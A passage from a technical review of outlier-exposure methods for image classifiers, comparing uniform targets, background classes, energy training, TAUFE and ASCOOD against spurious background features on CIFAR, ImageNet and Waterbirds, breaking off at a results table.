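Instead of using uniform targets, developers can add a background class, meaning "none of these", and give every outlier that label. The ideal classifier then gives the background class a probability of 1 − p(i|x) and each original class a probability of p(i|x) × p(y|x,i). Dividing each original class's probability by the sum over the original classes gives p(y|x,i), as in ordinary training.

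The energy of an image is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its logits. Adding 1 to every logit lowers the energy by 1 without changing the softmax probabilities, and energy-based training relies on this. It combines the usual cross-entropy on labelled images with a penalty when a labelled image's energy is above a threshold m_in or an outlier's energy is below a higher threshold m_out. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the cross-entropy and the penalty do not conflict. The ideal class probabilities are exactly p(y|x,i), and the ideal energy is m_out − p(i|x) × (m_out − m_in), which falls steadily as p(i|x) rises.

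For the photograph of the distant animal, the ideal predictions are:

| Probability of being in-distribution | Uniform targets: camel, cow | Background class: camel, cow, neither | Energy: camel, cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.45, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 | any |

None of the three objectives stops the desert from counting as evidence for "camel" when the image is clearly in-distribution, but they differ in how strongly they discourage the model from using that evidence during training. With a background class, even a linear model could keep its weight from sand to "camel", as long as sand raised the score for "neither" by more and the presence of an animal cancelled that increase. Energy-based training likewise has no term that pushes the probabilities of "camel" and "cow" to be equal on an outlier. Only the uniform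 target does this, so if equalizing those probabilities is what makes outlier training useful, uniform targets should do better than the alternatives.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which the uniform target does worse than a background class, at least for detection. In their example, a classifier identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same everywhere, so the ideal prediction for a photograph of that side is uniform. If the outliers are poker chips, the prediction for those is uniform too, so the classifier's confidence can't be used to distinguish them from the coins, but a background class can.

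### What training does in practice

Real training may never reach the ideal classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues say that convergence to it "can be infinitely slow" and that each method may have its own inductive biases, meaning tendencies to learn some solutions before others. For example, a network might reduce its weight on sand before it has learned a unit that detects sand without an animal. If training stopped at that point, the network would have suppressed the feature after all. The network might also lack the capacity for such a unit, or learning to recognise outliers might change early layers that the classifier also uses.

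Their experiments test the role of shared layers most directly. They trained a network with K + 1 outputs. The first K classify labelled images in the usual way, and the last distinguishes labelled images from outliers. The two losses act on different outputs, so outliers can affect the classifier only through the layers below. The table compares this design's accuracy with that of the others, measured as the percentage of ordinary test images classified correctly. In the last row, the labelled data are Restricted ImageNet, which merges many of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones, and the outliers come from the remaining ImageNet classes.

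| Labelled data and outliers | No outliers | Uniform targets | Background class | Separate outlier output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, OpenImages | 95.16 | 95.06 | 95.21 | 95.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 80 Million Tiny Images | 94.84 | 95.74 | 95.63 | 96.08 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 94.84 | 94.80 | 94.51 | 94.71 |
| CIFAR-100, OpenImages | 77.16 | 77.19 | 77.61 | 77.35 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 Million Tiny Images | 75.96 | 76.73 | 75.82 | 76.52 |
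| Restricted ImageNet | 96.34 | 97.10 | 97.50 | 97.59 |

Many of these differences are too small to interpret, but uniform targets raised accuracy by more than half a point in three rows. The separate output raised it more in two of them, CIFAR-10 with 80 Million Tiny Images and Restricted ImageNet, and slightly less in the third, CIFAR-100 with 80 Million Tiny Images. The gain on CIFAR-10 is similar to the one Lee and colleagues reported for OAT in ordinary training with all the labels. They attributed theirs to the removal of undesirable features, but a similar gain appears when training doesn't require the classes to be equally likely on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues think accuracy most likely rises because the networks learn better internal representations.

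In theory, energy-based training leaves the class probabilities intact, but in practice, fine-tuning with OpenImages cut accuracy from 95.16% to 94.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.16% to 73.47% on CIFAR-100.

Shared layers also changed how confident the classifier was. Bitterwolf and colleagues set each CIFAR-10 detector to accept 95% of genuine images, then measured the share of outliers it wrongly accepted, averaged over seven collections it had not trained on. An ordinary classifier accepted 53.0% of outliers, while one that shared its layers with an outlier detector accepted 29.3%, even though no uniform target had ever been applied to its outputs. Learning to recognise outliers must therefore have changed the information that the shared layers passed to the classifier. This gives some support to the idea that outlier training can weaken undesirable features, although the effect was much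 less consistent on CIFAR-100.

However, a model can detect outliers well without any such change. The group also took an ordinary classifier that had never trained on outliers and combined its predictions with a separate network's estimate of p(i|x), using the theorem's formula. This combination wrongly accepted 16.0% of outliers, compared with 15.2% for outlier exposure. The classifier still used every spurious feature it had learned in ordinary training.

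Changing λ, the weight on outliers, gives similar evidence. As λ rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of new OpenImages pictures that the CIFAR-10 network wrongly accepted fell from 12.6% to 1.7%, while its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 95.1% and 95.4%. A network that stopped using useful background evidence would probably lose some accuracy on an ordinary test set. The steady accuracy fits better with a network that has learned to separate the outliers, but this is weak evidence because the experiment did not measure how much the network relied on backgrounds.

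#### Random labels instead of uniform targets

In *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that separates the objective from how a network learns it. They gave each outlier a new random label in every pass through the data. The loss and its gradient, averaged over the draws, are the same as with a uniform target, so both methods have the same ideal classifier.

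Wei and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 after giving 40% of the training images wrong labels. Accuracy was 77.87% without outliers, 78.12% with uniform targets and 86.29% with changing random labels. The last two methods share an objective, so the objective can't explain the eight-point gap between them. Wei and colleagues attribute the gain to the noise in training. The network can never fit labels that keep changing, so trying to fit them uses up capacity that would otherwise go to memorising the wrong labels. The noise also makes the network favour solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, which tend to generalise better.

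Their experiment was about wrong labels, not spurious features, but it weakens one argument for uniform targets. Lee and colleagues had found that an OAT network was slow to memorise random labels. If uniform targets generally slowed memorisation, they should have raised accuracy in this experiment by more than a quarter of a point.

#### Close outliers, scarce labels and small models

The choice of outliers affects how easily a network can meet the uniform target without dropping undesirable features. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that if the outliers are shrunk with a different resizing method from the labelled images, the network can learn to detect the resizing. It then meets the target almost perfectly without learning anything about what the pictures show. Using house numbers as outliers causes a similar problem because they look so unlike the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. The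 networks learned to separate them perfectly, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not improve.

If an outlier has the same scenery and processing as the labelled images, the network can't use these easy routes, because the main difference left is the missing animal. Even then, it could use the unit for sand without an animal and keep its weight on sand. *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* (2022), which deals with text classifiers, warns of a different risk, that uniform targets can reduce accuracy when some outliers resemble the known classes. In theory, such outliers would lower the classifier's confidence without changing its choices, so any loss of accuracy suggests that training has stopped short of the ideal. The paper's alternative loss penalises an outlier only when the classifier is more confident about it than about labelled examples.

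The method might help more when labels are scarce, since Lee and colleagues found their largest gains in ordinary training with only 2,500 labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues had much less success with 5,000 labels. Their CIFAR-10 network with uniform targets reached 72.5% accuracy with OpenImages as outliers and only 41.2% with 80 Million Tiny Images. Networks with a separate outlier output reached 86.7% and 82.7%, although they also trained on the other 45,000 CIFAR-10 images without class labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues reported no comparison without outliers, but 41.2% is well below the 65.4% that Lee and colleagues' ordinary network achieved with half as many labels. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two groups used different training schedules and Lee and colleagues had filtered out outliers resembling CIFAR-10 pictures. Still, they suggest that scarce labels alone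 don't make uniform targets helpful.

There is less evidence on capacity. In a toy experiment in *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), a network with a random half of its weights removed relied less on a spurious feature than the full network did. Both networks separated the two classes well. The experiment used no outliers, so it shows only that size can affect which features a network uses.

*LoCoOp* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) restricts training much more severely. It builds on CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its features with a list of numbers, called an embedding, for the text describing each class. LoCoOp learns only part of that text. It treats background regions of the training photographs as outliers and pushes their features away from the class embeddings. Because the image features stay fixed, training can't add a unit that detects empty scenery and has to change the embeddings,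 much as a linear model has to change its weights. Miyai and colleagues argue that this removes background information from the embeddings. They report better outlier detection than earlier methods with as little as one labelled image per class, though this can't confirm that the background information has gone.

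## The feature-level alternative and the problem of entanglement

A uniform target constrains what a network predicts on outliers, but not how its internal layers represent them. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, Park and colleagues from KAIST and NAVER proposed constraining those layers directly. Their method, task-agnostic undesirable feature deactivation (TAUFE), trains the penultimate layer to output zeros on every outlier, so that an empty dune gives the final layer nothing to treat as evidence for "camel".

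Park and colleagues had two objections to OAT, the uniform-target method of Lee and colleagues. The first is that OAT needs a softmax layer. A network that draws a box around a bird outputs four coordinates instead of class probabilities, so a uniform target has no meaning for it, even though it can also rely on the background. The second is that uniform targets entangle desirable and undesirable features in the penultimate layer, so the undesirable ones still interfere with predictions. The first objection is clearly right, but the second is much harder to establish.

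### How TAUFE trains a network

TAUFE replaces the uniform-target term with a penalty on the squared length of the activations:

loss = [usual loss on labelled images] + λ × [average of z₁² + … + z_d² over outliers]

Here z₁ to z_d are the penultimate activations. In each step, the labelled images update the whole network, while the outliers update only the feature extractor. In the dune example from the first section, the sand activation is 1 and the weight from sand to "camel" is 2. The penalty reduces the activation but doesn't change the weight. If the activation falls to 0.1, sand adds 0.2 to the camel logit instead of 2.

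The paper formally defines desirable and undesirable features by thresholds on their correlation with the class labels, but the training procedure does not use these definitions. Outliers have no class labels, and the procedure never calculates this correlation. It penalises every activation that responds to an outlier, including any that the classifier needs.

A network can also lower the penalty while still using sand to predict "camel". Halving every activation and doubling every final-layer weight leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. Park and colleagues used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which discourages this rescaling but does not prevent it. Alternatively, the network could replace its sand activation with max(0, sand + animal − 1). This is 1 for an animal in a desert and 0 for an empty dune, so the dune incurs no penalty, but sand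 still counts towards "camel" when an animal is present. TAUFE's objective, like the uniform target, therefore does not require the network to stop using the feature.

### The argument about the decision boundary

The case against OAT is geometric. The final layer has a list of weights for each class, w_k, which acts as a template for that class. The squared distance from an image's activations z to a template is

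‖z − w_k‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖w_k‖² − 2 z·w_k

where z·w_k is the logit. If all the templates have the same length, the class with the highest logit is the one with the nearest template. A uniform prediction requires equal logits, so it puts the outlier at the same distance from every template, on the decision boundary between the classes. A camel in the desert shares features with the empty dune, so Park and colleagues expect those features to pull its activations towards the boundary, and so towards the cows.

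Suppose there are two activations. The first is positive for camels and negative for cows, and the second responds to scenery. The templates are (1, 1) for camel and (−1, 1) for cow, so the boundary is the line where the first activation is zero. A dune at (0, 3) would meet OAT's uniform target, because both logits are 3. If a camel alone gives (2, 0), a cow alone gives (−2, 0), and the desert adds the dune's (0, 3) to each, they move to (2, 3) and (−2, 3). The angle between them shrinks from 180 degrees to about 67.

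However, the predictions don't change. Without the desert, the camel's logits are 2 and −2, and with it they are 5 and 1. The difference is 4 in both cases, so the probability of "camel" stays at about 0.98. Any vector on the boundary adds the same amount to both logits, which doesn't change the softmax output. In their supplement, Park and colleagues represent OAT's effect partly by adding such a vector to each class's features, and that part cancels in the same way. This kind of entanglement can cause errors only if something else goes wrong. For example, training may equalise the logits only approximately, or a developer may later train a new final layer on the same activations.

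Park and colleagues' measurements have the same limitation. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of activations that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They averaged it over pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, using networks trained with scenes from the LSUN collection as outliers. The average was 0.116 (an angle of about 83 degrees) for a standard network, 0.286 (73 degrees) for OAT and 0.095 (85 degrees) for TAUFE. OAT brought the classes closer together, as expected from the argument. But a shared component like the desert's raises the similarity without changing any prediction, and the OAT network was more accurate than the standard one on this pair of datasets (94.61% against 94.22%). The study reports the measurement only for this pair.

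### Zero activations and an earlier penalty

Uniform targets don't force a network into the arrangement that Park and colleagues describe. If the final layer has no bias terms (constants added to each logit), all-zero activations make every logit zero and the prediction uniform. TAUFE's target of all-zero activations is therefore on the decision boundary, and OAT allows a network to put its outliers there too.

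Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, had already proved that zero activations minimise the uniform-target loss in such a network. They noted that other solutions may exist, because any activations at right angles to all the class weights also give equal logits. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so making the logits equal imposes nine linear conditions on the penultimate layer's activations. That layer has 512 activations in ResNet-18, the network that Park and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, which leaves at least 503 dimensions free. OAT therefore permits entanglement but does not require it.

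Dhamija and colleagues also proposed a penalty on the squared length of the activations, three years before TAUFE. Their Objectosphere loss keeps the uniform target on outliers, adds the length penalty and penalises labelled images whose activations are shorter than a minimum ξ. The minimum stops a network from satisfying the length penalty by shrinking its activations on all images. TAUFE's loss does not prevent this. Dhamija and colleagues wanted to help networks reject unfamiliar inputs, and Park and colleagues do not cite their work.

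In one experiment, Dhamija and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits, with Latin letters as outliers, and then tested it on characters from the Devanagari script. The table gives the average length of the penultimate activations:

| Training | Digits | Devanagari characters |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 94.90 | 32.27 |
| Uniform targets | 50.14 | 1.50 |
| Uniform targets and length penalties | 76.80 | 2.19 |

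Uniform targets alone brought the penultimate activations for unfamiliar characters close to zero, but this network had only two such activations. With ten class templates spread around a plane, almost the only way to equalise the logits is to set both activations to zero, so the result may not carry over to a layer with 512 activations.

The length penalties made more difference in a CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 penultimate activations. Dhamija and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the network wrongly accepted 1% of house-number images, then measured the share of CIFAR-10 images it both accepted and classified correctly. That share was 46.0% with no outliers in training, 42.8% with uniform targets, and 50.7% with uniform targets plus the length penalties.

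In *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) plotted the activations of a CIFAR-10 network after outlier exposure, which uses uniform targets. Images of house numbers, which the network had not trained on, had moved away from the labelled images but still lay in almost the same subspace. Wu and colleagues then added a loss that pushes outliers to right angles with every class template, and another that pulls labelled images towards their own template. They describe this as the first approach to separate features in this way, although the Objectosphere loss is six years older.

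With CIFAR-100 as the labelled data, the two added losses cut the share of outliers that the detector wrongly accepted from 37.8% to 29.5%. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 76.10%, compared with 76.04% for ordinary outlier exposure. Ordinary outlier exposure lets outliers keep long activations if these don't affect the logits, so a labelled image could share a large component with them. The small difference in accuracy suggests that such sharing does little harm to ordinary classification.

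### The proof that TAUFE keeps desirable features

Park and colleagues also give a short proof that their own method avoids entanglement. They write the activations on a labelled image as a sum, f(x) = f_desirable(x) + f_undesirable(x). An outlier has no desirable features, so its activations are all undesirable, and the penalty reduces them to zero. Labelled images share these undesirable features, so their activations are reduced to f_desirable(x).

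The last step assumes what the proof sets out to show, that training can remove the undesirable part of a labelled image's activations and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose an early layer has a detector for curved beige outlines, which responds to both dunes and humps. The easiest way to stop it responding to dunes is to weaken it, but this also weakens its response to humps. Training on the labelled images would counteract this, and the outcome would depend on λ. The proof also requires outliers that contain all of the undesirable features and none of the desirable ones.

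Some evidence suggests that features combine additively. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that on Waterbirds, the logits for a bird on a background are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and for the background alone. But many different activations can produce the same logits, so this doesn't show that the activations also add. Nor does it show that training on the background alone would leave the response to the bird intact.

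### Accuracy in three tasks

Park and colleagues compared standard training, OAT and TAUFE on image classification, averaging each result over five runs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent with 500 labelled images and with the full training set. With 500 labelled images, OAT and TAUFE also used 500 outliers. ImageNet-10 consists of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, here at 64 or 224 pixels.

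| Labelled data and outliers | Standard, 500 | OAT, 500 | TAUFE, 500 | Standard, all | OAT, all | TAUFE, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 38.58 | 40.55 | 41.58 | 94.22 | 94.38 | 94.45 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 38.58 | 40.73 | 42.51 | 94.22 | 94.61 | 95.02 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 11.07 | 10.92 | 11.30 | 73.84 | 74.82 | 75.38 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 11.07 | 11.27 | 12.26 | 73.84 | 75.15 | 75.69 |
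| ImageNet-10 (64), other classes | 38.82 | 38.95 | 42.80 | 78.30 | 79.29 | 81.09 |
| ImageNet-10 (64), Places365 | 38.82 | 41.06 | 43.25 | 78.30 | 79.30 | 80.89 |
| ImageNet-10 (224), other classes | 44.82 | 46.41 | 48.39 | 86.97 | 87.66 | 89.24 |
| ImageNet-10 (224), Places365 | 44.82 | 48.10 | 50.08 | 86.97 | 88.78 | 89.06 |

TAUFE did best in every row. The paper's introduction reports an advantage over OAT of "up to 9.88%", but this is a relative figure. OAT's accuracy was 38.95% and TAUFE's was 42.80%, a difference of 3.85 percentage points. With the full training set, TAUFE's advantage over OAT ranged from 0.07 to 1.80 points and was below one point in five of the eight rows.

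The comparison also favours TAUFE. Park and colleagues tuned λ for their own method, choosing 0.1 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.01 for ImageNet-10, but left OAT's at 1. Lee and colleagues had themselves used a much lower weight on their full ImageNet set, and TAUFE's largest full-data gains are on ImageNet.

For box regression, the networks learned to draw a box around a bird or a car. The measure was intersection over union, the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The outliers were Places365 scenes or ImageNet pictures, with all bird and vehicle classes removed. TAUFE improved on standard training in every comparison. The largest relative gain was on cars with 4,000 training images, from 86.54% to 89.11%. With the full training sets, the gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.76 points. These results support the first objection to OAT, since the penalty works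 without class probabilities, but they don't bear on entanglement.

The third task, weakly supervised localisation, comes closest to testing reliance on backgrounds. Park and colleagues trained the networks only on class labels and used their activations to locate the object. They counted a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 50%. With 2,000 bird images and ImageNet outliers, standard training located 54.45% of the birds, OAT 55.24% and TAUFE 59.68%. With the full set, standard training located 64.02%, OAT 64.91% and TAUFE 65.56%. On cars with Places365 outliers, OAT did better than TAUFE, with 68.58% against 67.64% for 4,000 images and 71.66% against 71.62% for the full set.

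Better localisation suggests that the activations had become more concentrated on the object, as we would expect if the networks relied less on scenery. It doesn't show whether the networks would still recognise a bird on an unusual background. Park and colleagues did not reverse a correlation or measure worst-group accuracy for a known spurious feature. They also did not apply the penalty to random noise or to the labelled images themselves, so some of the gain could come from keeping activations small in general.

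#### Detection and attacks

If TAUFE suppressed features that many image collections share, unfamiliar images should produce weak activations and be easier to detect. Park and colleagues tested this by training with LSUN scenes as outliers and trying to detect images of house numbers. They set the detectors to accept 95% of genuine images. With a confidence-based detector, the share of house numbers wrongly accepted rose from 20.67% to 22.96% for CIFAR-10 and from 45.76% to 47.89% for CIFAR-100. This share also rose with an energy-based detector, although one of their other measures of detection improved in three of the four comparisons.

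Park and colleagues point out that they did not design TAUFE for detection. Detection scores are also weak evidence about which features a classifier uses. Still, the result provides no evidence that suppressing the features of indoor and outdoor scenes also suppressed those of house numbers.

In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, TAUFE raised accuracy under attack from 44.26% to 45.48% with LSUN outliers, and to 44.37% with images of house numbers as outliers. Park and colleagues gave no figure for OAT in this test. Like Lee and colleagues before them, they list the choice of outliers as an unsolved problem, because they have no theory that predicts which collection will help.

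### Whether networks separate the features at all

Both methods depend on whether a network represents the camel and the desert separately. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a 2025 paper, hypothesizes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations, in which functions that should be independent influence each other. Results from experiments with known spurious features are more mixed.

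*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) measures entanglement on images that place a handwritten digit next to a CIFAR-10 photograph. The photograph determines the label, and the digit is a spurious feature. Chew and Wang replaced one part at a time with the same part of another image and recorded how much each replacement changed the network's output. If the network ignores the digit, the photograph's share of the total change is 100%.

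In a network trained with the correlation, many filters in the last convolutional layer responded to both the digit and the photograph, but at each location a filter's response usually depended on only one of them. Global average pooling then averages each filter's responses over all locations into a single penultimate activation, which mixes the responses to the digit with those to the photograph. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the change in the final predictions, compared with 95.6% in a network trained on digits that carried no information about the label. Retraining the final layer on data without the correlation raised the share only to 81.6%. When Chew and Wang replaced the averaging with a mechanism that learns which locations to use, the share reached 95.2%.

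The networks that Park and colleagues used for classification normally have this averaging step, so TAUFE's penalty acts on activations in which the features are already merged. Its gradient still reaches the earlier layers, where it could reduce a filter's response to sand. But if the same filter also responds to humps elsewhere in the image, changing its weights may reduce both responses. Separation by location also fails when the features are in the same place. On coloured digits, where the colour is the spurious feature, Chew and Wang's mechanism did about as well as retraining the final layer.

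Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks can learn a desirable feature well even when they rely on a spurious one. They trained a network on bird pictures in which the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. For a second network, trained only on matching backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may already have had useful features for recognising birds.

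This suggests that the problem often lies in how the final layer weights the features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) supports this explanation by comparing standard training with group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a network to do well on the group where it performs worst. Most of the robust method's improvement over standard training came from better weights in the final layer, and the desirable features were no better.

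A feature can be recovered even when every activation mixes it with another. Suppose one activation equals hump + sand and another equals hump + 2 × sand. A final layer that gives them weights of 2 and −1 outputs hump alone, but with more noise. If each activation has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the output has a standard deviation of about 0.22.

Recovery also depends on the data. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), standard training learns desirable features well only if they predict the label with much less noise than the spurious ones. If they predict it with more noise, training can leave the network with worse features than it started with. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found that, on medical data, retraining the final layer can raise worst-group accuracy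 but leaves networks susceptible to spurious correlations.

#### Feature contamination

Entanglement can arise without a spurious correlation. *Feature contamination* traces this to neurons that respond mainly to one class. Suppose the sky is equally bright in pictures of camels and cows. In a linear network, camel pictures increase a neuron's weight on the sky and cow pictures reduce it by the same amount, so the effects cancel. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on cow pictures gets no gradient from them, so only the increase remains. Neurons that respond to cows gain a weight on the sky in the same way.

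The study proves that a two-layer ReLU network trained under these conditions has almost no error on familiar data but a large error when the background changes. The large error occurs even though the desirable features predict the label perfectly and are orthogonal to the background features.

The evidence from deep networks is less direct. The researchers trained new networks to copy CLIP's internal representations, which are unusually robust to changes in the data. On ImageNet-based tests, the copies were about as accurate as CLIP on familiar images but closed only about half of the robustness gap between standard networks and CLIP. The researchers argue that spurious correlations can't explain the remaining gap, because the copies should have inherited any that CLIP had. In another experiment, they padded CIFAR-10 images with red pixels unrelated to the label, and visualisations of the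 learned features changed colour. Neither experiment measured how much contamination contributes to errors.

This mechanism gives a better argument for a feature-level penalty than the decision boundary does. Suppose a camel neuron computes max(0, hump + sky), a cow neuron computes max(0, horns + sky), and the classifier's score is the first minus the second. During training, the sky has a value of 1. On a picture of an empty sky, both neurons output 1 and the score is 0, so the prediction is already uniform and OAT has nothing to correct. If the sky changes to −1, both neurons output 0 for a camel with a hump of 1, and the classifier can no longer recognise it.

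TAUFE's penalty on the same empty sky is 1² + 1² = 2. Its gradient reduces both neurons' weights on the sky but does not change their weights on humps or horns, because the picture contains neither. Once the sky weights reach zero, the camel scores 1 whatever the sky looks like. Neither study tested this prediction, and a deeper network could still satisfy the penalty without removing the feature.

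*Feature contamination* suggests restricting training to the directions that contain only desirable features, but says that finding those directions without knowing the features is an open problem. Activations on outliers could be used to estimate the directions to exclude, if the outliers contain the relevant backgrounds and nothing that defines the classes.

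## Waterbirds: outliers that show only the background

The Waterbirds benchmark consists of birds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs pasted onto land or water scenery from the Places collection (Regmi, 2026, supplement to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*). Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so an experimenter knows that the background is the undesirable feature and can easily make outliers that show only the background by leaving out the bird.

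*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) calls such a picture a spurious outlier. It contains the "environmental" features of the training images, such as the scenery, but none of the "invariant" features that define the classes. Examples are a boat on a lake and an empty lake. A picture of a house number has neither kind of feature, so it is an ordinary outlier.

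### Detection as the correlation strengthens

Ming and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Waterbirds, in which 50%, 70% or 90% of each type of bird had the matching background. They used no outliers in training. They then set an energy-based detector to accept about 95% of genuine bird pictures and measured the percentage of outliers it wrongly accepted, averaged over four runs:

| Outliers | 50% matching | 70% matching | 90% matching |
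|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water without birds | 59.9 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Other scenes (LSUN) | 22.6 | 43.3 | 52.7 |
| House numbers | 15.3 | 25.5 | 43.9 |

Detection got worse as the correlation strengthened, even for house numbers. But for the empty scenes, the share accepted rose by only about one standard deviation between runs (12 to 13 points) when the correlation went from 50% to 70%, and it barely rose further at 90%. The trend was clearer for handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where the share of spurious outliers accepted rose from 5.4% with no correlation to 13.5% and then 30.5% as the correlation strengthened.

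In the first column, only half of the birds match their background, so the background gives no information about the type of bird, yet the detector still accepted 60% of the empty scenes. Much of the difficulty must therefore have a cause other than a correlation between bird and background, probably that an empty lake looks like most of the area of a training picture.

The networks' choice of class is better evidence that they relied on the background. They classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds, but 19.3% of the empty land scenes. A network that did not use the difference between land and water would have classified similar shares of both as waterbirds. On CelebA, with grey hair as the class and gender as the spurious feature, the networks classified 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

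### Why a background alone can produce high confidence

Ming and colleagues also prove that a classifier can be the best possible one in every training environment and still be confident about a spurious outlier. An environment here is a source of data with its own typical background, modelled as a different average for the background features. If there are no more environments than background features, and the averages are linearly independent, some weighted sum of these features is equally informative about the class in every environment. Call this sum u, and let β be its average for class +1 divided by its variance, a ratio that is the same in every environment. The best linear classifier then gives u a weight of 2β in every environment. A method that looks for a classifier that works equally well everywhere, such as invariant risk minimisation, therefore does not rule out a classifier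 that relies on u.

If an outlier's other features carry no information about the class and both classes are equally common, the classifier gives class +1 a probability of σ(2βu), where σ is the two-class softmax. With β = 1, a background with u = 2.3 produces a probability of 0.99. The theorem shows that for any confidence between 0 and 1, some background produces it, but not how common such backgrounds are.

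The theorem applies only to classifiers that have never trained on outliers, so training on empty scenes with uniform targets could still remove this confidence.

Ming and colleagues also tested five training methods meant to stop a network from relying on the background. When 70% of backgrounds matched the bird type, the detector accepted 74.2% of the empty scenes after ordinary training. The best of the five methods, group distributionally robust optimisation, reduced this to 70.8%, a small change compared with the variation between runs.

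### Reducing reliance on a known background

Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that these methods failed because of how Ming and colleagues had set them up. Ming and colleagues split the environments by background alone, so one contained all the water pictures and the other all the land pictures. Group distributionally robust optimisation could then change the balance between water and land, but most of the birds on water would still be waterbirds.

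Zhang and Ranganath instead weight each training image by p(y)/p(y|z), where y is the type of bird and z is the background. Suppose the two types are equally common and 90% of each have the matching background. A waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a landbird on water gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The two groups then have equal total weight, so water no longer predicts the type of bird.

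The detection metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine image above a random outlier, so guessing gives 50%. With 70% of backgrounds matching, reweighting raised the AUROC on empty scenes from 82.1% to 86.9%, with standard errors of about 1.6 points. Using the outer border of each picture in place of a background label gave similar results. Results on Waterbirds also varied with the random seed that generates the dataset, so small differences between studies may mean little.

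For detectors that use the penultimate layer, an added penalty makes the activations less informative about the background. The penalty helped on Waterbirds but not on coloured digits, and its results on CelebA varied widely when the correlation was strong.

Reducing reliance on the background therefore helps detection, at least when the developer can identify the background in advance. The gain is modest, which fits the finding that empty scenes are hard to detect even without a correlation. But training on outliers depends on the converse, that learning to be uncertain about empty scenes makes a network rely less on the background when a bird is present, and this does not follow from Zhang and Ranganath's result.

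### How ASCOOD makes outliers from the training images

Regmi tries to train on pictures that keep the background and lose the bird, without collecting any new images. Regmi cites two earlier methods, Kirby and BackMix, that use inpainting to obtain the background. The new method, ASCOOD, damages the object where it stands. On Waterbirds, it works as follows:

1. The network computes the logit for the correct class, such as "waterbird", and the gradient of that logit with respect to every colour value in the picture. This is a form of pixel attribution. A large gradient means that a small change to the value would have a large effect on the logit.
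2. ASCOOD keeps the largest 10% of the gradients and sets the rest to zero.
3. It multiplies the remaining gradients by a large number α and adds them to the picture. During training, α falls steadily from 300 to 30, because the early gradients are unreliable and need a stronger disturbance to destroy the bird.
4. The network trains on the original picture with its true label and on the damaged picture with a uniform target.

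The loss is that of outlier exposure, with the damaged pictures as the outliers. (Regmi writes the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction, but the gradient in the paper is the one for outlier exposure.)

ASCOOD also standardises each picture's penultimate activations by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then multiplies them by a constant c. With m activations, the resulting vector always has length c√(m − 1). Regmi uses this step to limit overconfidence, but it also prevents the network from meeting the uniform target with the all-zero activations that TAUFE requires. Because the length is fixed, the outliers' vectors have to differ from those of the labelled pictures in direction.

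Adding the gradient raises the logit for the correct class, so the network may classify the image as a waterbird more confidently even as the bird disappears. This confident mistake produces a large correction during training. Subtracting the gradient would also damage the bird, but it would lower the logit and make the outlier too easy. Regmi compared the two on a dataset of car models, with other car models as the test outliers. The detector wrongly accepted 40.8% of these outliers when ASCOOD added the gradient and 60.2% when it subtracted it.

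However, the attribution step finds the pixels that the network uses, which may not be the ones that define the class. If the network relies mainly on the water, the largest gradients could fall there, and ASCOOD would then damage the water and keep the bird. Regmi assumes that the bird has the larger gradients and shows a few pictures in which the damage does fall on the bird.

### What ASCOOD achieved on Waterbirds and CelebA

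About 90% of the birds in Regmi's version of Waterbirds had the matching background. For CelebA, the task was again to recognise grey hair, and bald men were the spurious outliers. The table shows the percentage of spurious outliers that each detector wrongly accepted. The detector ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the picture before measuring confidence.

| Training and detector | Waterbirds | CelebA |
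|---|---|---|
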